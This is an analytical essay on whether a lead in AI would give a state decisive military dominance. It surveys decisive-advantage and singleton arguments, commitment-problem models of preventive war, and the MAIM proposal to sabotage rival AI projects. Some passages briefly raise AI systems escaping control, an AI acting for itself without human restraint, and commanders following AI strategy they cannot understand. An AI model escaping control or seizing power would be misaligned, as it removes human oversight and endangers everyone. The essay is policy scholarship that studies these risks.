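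The carrier case is less clear-cut than this. Japan massed six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, so its navy had grasped the idea, and American shipyards later built far more carriers than Japan could. The atomic bomb fits Marshall's rule even less well. The United States used it three weeks after the first test, dropped it from a type of bomber it was already flying, and needed no new doctrine to devastate two cities. How much organisation matters may therefore depend on whether a lead in AI produces tools that an army has to learn to use or a weapon that is effective with little change in how the army fights.

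Military AI has so far looked more like the carrier. Before capable agents arrived, CSET found that neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces around AI. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* criticises an official US Air Force document on AI for including very little about how to fight a battle. When American forces used AI to help strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, they drew on decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people, as Lindsay points out in The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*. A state that built better AI first but lacked such infrastructure and people could lose much of its lead while it acquired them.

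### Winning battles and getting results

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) accepts that AGI would change "the nature of war" if it did produce "wonder-weapons", such as a cyberattack that disarms an enemy completely. But he argues that the old gap between military power and political results would remain, so he is using the phrase more loosely than Clausewitz's followers do.

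Weisiger argues that intelligence can achieve only so much in the fighting itself, because opponents in war avoid being predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, even a perfect player wins only a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random. When Germany conquered France in 1940, it deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come. Had they reacted sooner and moved forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off the advancing German army. An AGI might have come up with the same plan, Weisiger says, but it would still have been a gamble. The comparison with games has limits, because a state with better weapons and sensors has an advantage that neither player has in rock-paper-scissors.

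The rest of the argument concerns what happens after a victory. The United States failed to install its preferred governments in Iraq and Afghanistan for reasons other than a lack of military capacity. AI might produce better propaganda, but Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade people to act against their core interests. They might resist harder if they suspected that an AGI had written every message that favoured the occupier.

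How far this applies depends on what the victor wants. In 1991 the United States and its allies achieved their stated aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait, which did not require Iraqis to cooperate afterwards. After 2003 the United States wanted a stable and friendly government in Baghdad, and overwhelming military superiority was not enough to secure one. A lead in AI could likewise be very useful for sinking a fleet or wrecking a rival's data centres, but much less useful for governing people who reject the new order.

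Occupiers have needed local people to work, inform and obey, partly because soldiers are scarce and expensive. A state with enough robots and automated surveillance might hold a country without much cooperation, relying on what Schelling called brute force rather than coercion. Nobody knows what that would cost or whether it would work, and the occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan are poor guides to it.

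### If leaders delegate ends as well as means

The continuity view also assumes that people choose what a war is for. Suppose a cabinet told an AI system to end a war and let it decide which terms were acceptable. The system might give up a province in return for a trade concession that no minister had thought of. The war would still have a purpose, and people would still live with the result, but humans would no longer set the policy directing it, so the first premise of the continuity view would be false.

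A defender of this view could reply that rulers have always delegated to generals and envoys, and that the cabinet could still overrule the AI. This is a fair answer as long as ministers understand the AI's recommendations well enough to reject them. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI should shape operational and strategic command decisions, but acknowledges that its most decisive recommendations may be incomprehensible. Human commanders who followed such recommendations would be carrying out the AI's strategy.

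No government is known to have given an AI authority over its war aims, but software that narrows a leader's options can also shape those aims, for instance if every option assumes that the enemy's government must fall. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) summarises the work of Elise Annett and James Giordano, who call the AI systems in American military networks "epistemic actors" because of this filtering role. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic sees a similar danger in the AI agents that armed forces now use for intelligence analysis and battle management, and argues that they threaten human judgment in ways that safeguards may be unable to fix.

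Habit could have the same effect, because people tend to trust automated advice too readily. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was keeping its users sharp or monitoring how AI affected them. Goldfarb and Lindsay may be right that judgment becomes more valuable as prediction gets easier, but an organisation under pressure can still fail to supply it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay contradict Payne most directly on the role of people. They expect people to become more important as armies rely more on AI, while Payne expects machines to take over many of the decisions people now make. They cannot both be right about the same kind of decision, such as when to commit reserves. The two camps also disagree about whether AI will favour the attacker. Payne thinks it will, and that a marginal lead might be decisive. Weisiger expects well-supplied defences that use advanced AI to become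 even harder to break, and thinks the first state to deploy AGI would gain comparatively little from being first.

The two views are otherwise largely compatible. People could go on choosing the aims of a war while machines fought it in ways no human would, which is roughly the future Payne describes in *I, Warbot*. Both views also start from the fact that governments cannot fully specify what they want. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armies will need people beside the machines to supply the missing judgment, while Payne worries about what the machines will do without it. If people kept control of the aims, the remaining dispute would be largely about words. Payne would say that one aspect of war's nature had changed, and a follower of Clausewitz would say that only war's character had.

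## The view that a lead in AI would be decisive

Unlike Weisiger, some writers expect the first state with AGI to gain nearly everything. Most of them have superintelligence in mind. They argue that once AI takes over AI research, a small lead will grow, the leader will turn its research capacity into weapons and industry, and rivals will lose the means to resist before they can catch up. Payne argues separately that the best military algorithm would beat all the others, which could hold even if nobody built a superintelligence.

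### From Bostrom's singleton to Aschenbrenner

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still more intelligent successor. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) thought that if one agency made a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), it could use its lead to stop others from catching up, and a singleton could arise. He defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic.

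Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and readers soon argued about whether anyone had ever had one. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion led by Katja Grace, one participant cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others replied that epidemics and local rebels accounted for much of the Spanish success. Another suggested example was the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

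In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a very fast change in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A project with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to be robbed by it.

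The idea reached many more people through *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI about a year later. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that states with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it.

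*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and collects statements of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compared a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, although they want to deter states from seeking such a monopoly. The view also appears in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press that urges the "Free World" to win the race to AGI.

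### AI that does AI research

The argument starts from the premise that AI will do most or all of the work of improving AI, so the number of human experts will no longer limit progress. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks assert this, and some of their critics accept it. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of a well-known scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years, agrees that this will happen but expects it to take longer.

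Even if the premise is true, AI progress could accelerate less than the doctrine's supporters expect. Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes chips, electricity and time. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. According to Amadori and colleagues, the doctrine's supporters reply that AI would also speed up the design and production of chips. But factories and power stations take years to build today, so this would help a leader slowly at first.

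The speed at which AI goes from human level to strong superintelligence affects how many projects are still competing when it gets there. Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that when Bostrom was writing, many people imagined AI as a program that could rewrite its own code within hours. The first such program could leave everyone else decades behind before they noticed. Today's language models need long training runs, so Pimpale expects the transition to take months or years. Several projects might then go through it at the same time, with none far ahead.

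### How a small lead could grow

The doctrine also assumes that once AI drives its own improvement, a project with a slight lead will pull further ahead. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), calls this a flywheel because better AI does better research, which produces better AI.

A short lead in AI can become a huge difference in capability if automation speeds up AI research. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. If AI research capacity doubles every six months, the leader always has twice as much as the rival. If automation cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead gives the leader 64 times as much.

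But the rival reaches the same point half a year later and gets the same acceleration. If the leader's progress then slows, because it lacks chips or has already made the easy discoveries, the gap closes again. According to Amadori and colleagues, the doctrine holds that any gap "could only grow over time". This claim is too strong unless the acceleration continues indefinitely or the leader uses its six-month lead to hold the rival back.

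Leaks would also break this link. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney argues that supremacy depends on the size of the lead, and that being a week ahead would not be enough. China might keep the gap small by copying American methods or stealing model weights, the files that contain a trained AI. But he adds that China has fewer chips, so it might be unable to compete even with the same models. Aschenbrenner is less sure of an American lead than his reputation suggests. He thinks that China could build more power stations and data centres than the United States, and that American laboratories' poor security makes their secrets easy to steal.

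An Anthropic pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. In 2026, however, Pimpale still found most laboratories at similar levels. He suspects that this is largely because researchers take secrets with them when they change employers, and that it could end if governments began to treat AI research as a matter of national security.

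### From research to weapons and factories

A state with the best automated researchers would still have to turn their work into military power. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to develop a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates a century of progress with the years 1925 to 2025, when armed forces acquired jet aircraft, radar, stealth, reconnaissance satellites, drones and the atomic bomb.

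Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose technology he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If military technology advanced ten times faster than usual, a gap of the same size could open in two or three years.

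Pimpale identifies a limit on this acceleration, which engineers know as Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a new missile takes ten years, eight for design and analysis and two for flight tests. If AI reduced the eight years to nothing, the project would still take two years, so it would be five times faster. For a tenfold gain, the work that AI cannot speed up would have to take no more than a tenth of the original time. Better simulation and robotic test ranges might achieve that for some weapons, but it seems less likely for systems that have to work against an enemy trying to defeat them.

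The argument also depends on factories. Aschenbrenner thinks that robots could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year and build billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. Growth at that rate would still take years to produce an overwhelming advantage. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the first is about a quarter larger after one year and ten times larger after ten. Outproducing a rival by a wide margin would therefore require a lead of several years, or much faster industrial growth than even Aschenbrenner describes.

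Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives a more basic reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive. He compares AI to the combustion engine, since an army with better engines still had to build tanks and learn to use them. He was writing about narrow AI. A superintelligence might do much of the building and learning itself, but at first it would have to work through people and institutions. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the "many frictions" that could slow things down, but he argues that a decisive advantage would not require godlike technology.

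### Months, years and nuclear deterrents

China and Russia, unlike Iraq in 1991, have nuclear weapons, so a lead would have to overcome their ability to retaliate to be decisive against them. Aschenbrenner thinks it would. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces from inside the enemy's territory, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He concludes that a couple of years' lead would let a state destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties".

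Aschenbrenner also finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. He bases this on the premise that an intelligence explosion could turn roughly human-level AI into substantially superhuman AI within those months. The Gulf War comparison doesn't support the claim, since six months at ten times the normal pace would equal only five years of ordinary progress. A lead that short would leave no time for an industrial boom, but he suggests that the leader could use superhuman hacking to shut down enemy forces, small drone swarms to threaten every opposing leader, or engineered diseases.

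Delaney gives reasons to doubt that these methods would work against a nuclear power. A state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, which blocks the most obvious cyberattacks. Miniature drones sent to jam missile launchers would probably miss some of them, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. The attacker would also have to finish before the victim noticed and struck. Delaney still takes the case for a decisive advantage seriously, because chip production and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude. He estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. China could expect this even if a disarming strike were impossible.

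Delaney also distinguishes two conditions that Aschenbrenner tends to treat as one. A state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to get what it wants. If it can also get it with negligible losses, it has what Delaney calls an overwhelming advantage. A state certain to win a war against China might still lose several cities, so it could have a decisive advantage and choose not to use it.

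Pimpale's conclusion is closer to Aschenbrenner's, though he describes a slower path to a decisive advantage. He asks whether AI that can do most office work and programming, but is not necessarily superintelligent, could make known technologies, such as satellite surveillance and missile defence, cheap enough to support a disarming strike. He thinks it could, and estimates that this would take a state two to five years after it gained a sufficient lead in AI. He calls it an open question whether AI can speed up military production on the scale required.

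If that estimate is about right, a lead has to last longer than the build-up it makes possible. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, which would be far too short unless it grew. Meanwhile, the defender could build more missiles, hide them better and keep more of its forces on alert, although Pimpale expects the side with better AI to adapt faster. He concludes that the gap between the two states and how fast the attacker can deploy its weapons matter more than how capable the AI is in absolute terms.

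### The best algorithm against the rest

Payne's 2018 argument leaves out most of this chain. He claims that small advantages in the speed and accuracy of decisions "can translate disproportionately into dominance" on the battlefield. Two air forces might have similar aircraft, but if one side's software reacts slightly sooner and aims slightly better, that side will win somewhat more often than it loses, and these gains will add up over many encounters.

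If the better side has a 55 percent chance of winning any single engagement, and each result is independent, it has about an 84 percent chance of winning most of 101 engagements and a more than 99.9 percent chance of winning most of 1,001. With a 51 percent chance of winning each engagement, it has only about a 58 percent chance of winning most of 101.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the engagements are independent. All the aircraft on one side may run the same software, so a trick that fools one of them can fool the rest. In the extreme case, a single hidden flaw decides all 101 engagements, and the better side's chance of winning falls back to 55 percent, the same as in one engagement. Dependence can also help the better side, because each victory may destroy aircraft that the enemy cannot replace, which makes the next victory easier.

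Opponents also learn during a war. If the weaker side copied the better software after 30 engagements and fought the other 71 on equal terms, the better side's chance of winning most of the 101 would drop from 84 to about 62 percent. Something like this happened with drones in Ukraine. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) found that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each kept answering the other's innovations. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that Ukraine's growing use of drones brought no decisive strategic advantage because Russia recognised the new tactics and acquired its own drone arsenal.

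The best AI might not be as easy to copy as drones, however, and Payne expects technical barriers to limit how many states can keep up. His claim also applies only when other things are equal, which they seldom are in war, so a larger force with worse software could still win. He also points out that neither side may know beforehand whose AI is better. A state with the better AI might therefore fail to deter a rival that believes its own is superior.

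### A temporary edge and a permanent one

A country that can win most engagements is still far from dominating the world, and a lead that decides one war may not last. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating everyone else may require being safe from their future attacks as well as their present ones, which is much harder than being able to destroy them.

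The American atomic monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Some American officers and scientists, including the mathematician John von Neumann, had wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that superintelligence would be decisive "in the same sense as nukes" and would create the same temptation, though its holder might achieve a bloodless regime change instead of a massacre.

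The United States resisted the temptation. President Eisenhower rejected the idea of such a war because "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". Pimpale's definition of a decisive advantage therefore requires both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. A weapon that kills 99 percent of humanity might count for a terrorist group but would not count for a democracy. Bostrom thinks an AI acting for itself might be less inhibited. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports his view that many of the things that hold people back, such as reluctance to gamble everything on even odds, would not apply to a machine.

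On this view, a lead becomes permanent when its holder uses it to stop the other AI programmes. Amadori and colleagues describe doing this by force or threat. Bostrom suggested that surveillance and other security technologies might then keep a singleton stable forever. Permanence is the least tested part of the argument, because no state has ever prevented all the others from developing a major technology. Amadori and colleagues add that the winning state might not remain internally stable.

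Some supporters hope to get the same result by agreement. Amodei has written that democracies could use a lead in AI to secure an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed. Aschenbrenner would wait until an American victory was clearly coming and then offer China a deal. The United States would share the benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and in return China would accept limits on its own AI.

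The deal runs into the commitment problem, because nothing would force the United States to keep its promise once it could no longer lose. Delaney considers whether the United States could bind itself, for example by training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would accept such a strict constraint. If Chinese leaders shared this doubt, they would have good reason to act before the American lead became large enough for the United States to offer the deal.

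## The view that the greatest danger comes before the lead is secured

A government that expects a rival to gain lasting dominance has limited time to prevent it, and though its chances in a war may be poor this year, they could be worse next year. On this view, the most dangerous period is while a lead is growing and rivals can still attack the data centres and power stations that support it. Political scientists developed this reasoning long before AGI seemed close, to explain why governments start wars that leave both sides worse off.

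### Why states miss deals that both would prefer

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. One has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker one, so any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fail to reach such deals, and found two convincing answers.

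One is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and it has reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders underestimated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them by announcing its strength, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A state whose AI had found a way into an enemy's missile network would have a similar problem, because proving it would show the enemy what to repair.

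The other answer is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when both governments have all the relevant information. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both would prefer a guarantee of the rising state's good behaviour to a war, but know it will be worthless once that state is dominant.

Fearon adds that a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In his account, the United States fought Iraq in 1991 to stop it from controlling enough oil to have leverage over everyone who needed it, not because it expected Iraq to invade America. China could likewise fear an American lead in AI without expecting conquest, if it thought the lead would leave it unable to refuse American demands over trade or Taiwan.

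German leaders reasoned this way about Russia in 1914. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but it would have been tempted to break that promise once it grew stronger, so there was no point in proposing it. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon more cautiously concludes that fear of decline made German leaders more willing to gamble but did not cause the war alone, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

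### How fast a state has to fall behind

States rise and decline all the time, usually without a war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that whether a shift in power leads to war depends on its size and speed. A rising state can make concessions now, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less later than it could then win by fighting. If power shifts slowly, the concessions it can credibly offer are enough to keep the peace. War becomes rational when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting.

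A simple example shows how this works. Two states divide something worth 1 today and something worth 1 tomorrow, and a war today gives the winner both. The declining state would win with probability p₁ today and p₂ tomorrow, and war would cost it c. By attacking today it can expect 2p₁ − c. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is everything today, which is worth 1. Suppose the rival also sets the terms tomorrow. It will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is p₂ − c, or nothing if that is negative. So the declining state attacks if

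2p₁ − c > 1 + max(0, p₂ − c).

| Situation | p₁ | p₂ | c | Value of attacking | Best peace on offer | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline, cheap war | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Steep decline, costlier war | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | No |
| Milder decline, cheap war | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | No |
| No decline, cheap war | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | No |

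Even in the case of a steep decline and a war with small losses, there is a deal that both states would prefer to war. The rising state could give up everything today and 0.15 tomorrow. The declining state would get 1.15, more than the 1.1 it expects from attacking. The rising state would keep 0.85, more than the 0.8, minus its own losses, that it could expect from a war. But tomorrow the declining state will be too weak to collect the 0.15, and both governments know this today.

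The example is simplified in several ways. It has only two periods, so everything the rising state can offer today makes up half of what is at stake. If dominance lasted for generations, that offer would be a much smaller share. A state with a 20 percent chance of winning would never attack in the two-period version, but if there were ten periods and it had no chance of winning after the first, attacking would be worth 1.9 and waiting only 1.

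The example also assumes that the worst possible peace is worth zero. A government that expected a dominant rival to destroy it might value living under that rival tomorrow at −1, whether it had surrendered or lost a war. With the odds of the steep decline, it would then attack if the cost of war were below 0.8, compared with 0.2 in the original example.

The more destructive a war would be, the less likely a shift in power is to cause it. In Powell's model, the future is endless and the states are very patient. If fighting destroys a tenth of what they are dividing, a sudden shift of more than about 11 percentage points in the odds of winning is enough to cause a war, but no shift is large enough if fighting destroys half. An all-out nuclear war would destroy more than half of almost anything states might be dividing, so on this logic the danger comes mainly from attacks that a government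 expects to keep limited.

The example allows only for war or peace, so it also leaves out limited attacks. A state that wrecked a rival's data centres might stop its own odds from falling, though it would not win both periods. In the case of a steep decline and a low-cost war, stopping the fall would raise what the state could demand tomorrow from nothing to 0.5. Sabotage that worked half the time might therefore be worth trying if it cost less than 0.25, ignoring any concessions the rival would have made today to prevent it.

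### What leaders would have to believe

Real governments do not know these probabilities, so much depends on what they expect AI to do. At RAND, an American research organisation, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developed a framework for judging when those expectations could lead to an attack. It has four variables:

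- what kind of shift in power a state expects
- how well preventive action would work
- how much that action would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, which includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the paper's main finding. The odds of a preventive attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. Clark points out that this is awkward for people who advise governments, because convincing leaders that AGI will be powerful could make them more willing to attack.

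Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies this comparison to "preventive attacks" instead of "preventive war", so it also covers more limited strikes.

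The leader may be the one that starts the fighting, although most discussion of the subject imagines an attack by the state that is behind. Once a rival begins to catch up, the leader is the declining state in the example. Its AI may give it much better odds of success today, and it already knows that AGI is possible, whereas the state that is behind has to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast. A monopoly could therefore be dangerous for as long as it remains insecure.

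A little evidence supports the framework's view of how beliefs matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. This is weak evidence about what a president would do, because participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice.

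In early 2026, neither government seemed to hold the most dangerous beliefs. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. According to most reports on Chinese official opinion, experts in China saw the competition as gradual and thought that applying AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Mazarr accepts that this could change if one side suddenly faced possible strategic defeat.

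More clarity about AI would not necessarily make attacks less likely. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that racing makes developers cut corners, and warns that a state might strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

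Kreps is probably right when states exaggerate each other's progress, but Powell's reading of the 1930s suggests the opposite when their fears are accurate. Britain made concessions during the years it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. It became readier to fight as it grew more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a US race to superintelligence by using the assumptions of those who support it. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, rivals have a strong reason to go to war before the race is over. Anyone who doubts that rivals would react this way should also doubt at least one of those assumptions.

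### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts that a bid for dominance would provoke an attack, and proposes using the threat of that attack to deter the bid. It calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

On this reasoning, a state that rushes to build superintelligence may lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, which would threaten its rivals' survival. Either way, the rivals have reason to stop the project. They could secretly interfere with training runs, launch cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. A government that expects its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds has little to gain from starting. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation among the leading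 AI powers.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the arrangement is unlikely to remain stable without help, so it recommends that governments tell each other clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into them. MAIM is only one part of the strategy, under which states would also keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and continue competing by adopting AI in their economies and armed forces.

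In the terms of the example, MAIM tries to stop p₂ from falling. If nobody gains overwhelming power, there is no need for a promise not to misuse it. MAIM would also address the risk that a project loses control of its AI, which such a promise would not.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention two precedents for preventive action. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They support the claim that a rival's rise tempts people to attack, but are less encouraging for MAIM as a deterrent, since neither attack took place and both the Soviet Union and China built large arsenals.

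### Objections to MAIM

Much of the criticism comes from RAND, starting with Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr has since restated their objections. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney gives reasons to expect that China, at least, would be well informed, including its capable spies and the poor security of American AI projects. But many influential people in China doubt that scaling up language models will lead to superintelligence, so Chinese leaders might see an American project clearly and still misjudge where it was heading. (How well states can measure each other's AI is a large question in itself.)

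Even with perfect intelligence about its rival, a state would have to decide when to act. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so there would be no obvious time to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues seem aware of this difficulty and list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" of deterrence.

A partial answer is that sabotage can vary in severity. A rival could quietly spoil a training run in response to a small step, and save more serious measures for more serious provocations. But this deters only if the victim understands what happened. Damage that looks like an ordinary fault conveys no warning, and if the victim can tell who did it, it may retaliate. Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that a victim cannot easily deter covert attacks by threatening punishment if it may not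 know whom to punish.

Mazarr and his colleagues also think the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strong for bombing but weaker for cyberattacks, and a saboteur might need only to cause a delay. Much depends on whether the most advanced AI has to be trained at a few enormous sites. If it does, the RAND authors Clark quotes recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attack would achieve less. MAIM works only if data centres stay vulnerable, so a government cannot fully follow both MAIM and this recommendation.

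The most serious objection is that MAIM could make a crisis worse. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to block the attack, so the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to hurry and to hide their work. Rivals would watch for signs of this and might attack on a false alarm. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction by making peace depend on each side being ready to strike first. Mutual assured destruction worked because neither superpower could disarm the other with a first strike.

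Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in a later paper that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). This is a reasonable objection to relying on reassurance, but it does not make sabotage easier to control. MAIM plausibly explains why states might attack AI projects, but the case that the threat of attack would keep the peace is much weaker.

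### Making an attack less useful

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. The most important part is resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and defending the AI industry, protecting critical infrastructure and preparing society to cope with disruption. He sees a secure ability to retaliate as the real source of peace in the Cold War, and wants something similar for AI.

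*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) has a similar aim and also draws on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. The two proposals differ mainly in emphasis, with Mazarr giving more weight to mutual pledges and to dangers such as terrorism and AI systems escaping control.

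Protecting data centres makes an attack less likely to succeed and raises its cost. In the example, increasing the cost from 0.1 to 0.3 was enough to prevent war. But the declining state still ends up at its rival's mercy, and it stays peaceful only because it can do little to prevent that. Protection also takes time to build, and a rival that saw concrete going up around American data centres might decide to attack before the work was finished.

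The ability to withstand an AI-enabled attack does more, because it increases what the weaker state can expect to keep in the future. If both sides could survive such an attack and retaliate, neither would need to rely on the other's promises. However, both RAND proposals are mostly about what the United States should do for itself. To reassure China in this way, Washington would have to accept that China will have defences that American AI cannot overcome. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons will keep providing this protection whatever happens in AI. If he is right and governments believe it, much of the motive for a preventive attack disappears.

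### Showing that a leader would hold back

Patell and Guest try to address the promise of restraint itself, by which they mean a decision by the United States not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if it had AI that made this easy. They argue that rivals might not believe the promise because a country's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would act once nobody could constrain it, and because the people in charge, or their aims, may change.

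Because of these problems, several ordinary ways of showing good intentions would fail. For example, a public pledge by the United States would do little to reassure an adversary, even if the country staked its reputation on it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and a dominant state would care less about what other countries thought.

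Spending money to demonstrate sincerity works even less well. An expensive gesture is informative when a sincere state is more willing to pay for it than an insincere one. Here the aggressive state would gladly make the same gesture, because it has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack if it wants to survive long enough to dominate everyone.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about arrangements that would penalize breaking the promise. The United States could put many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States tried to overpower a rival. For this to work, the chips would have to be worth more than the gains from dominance, and those gains might be enormous. The United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked the rival.

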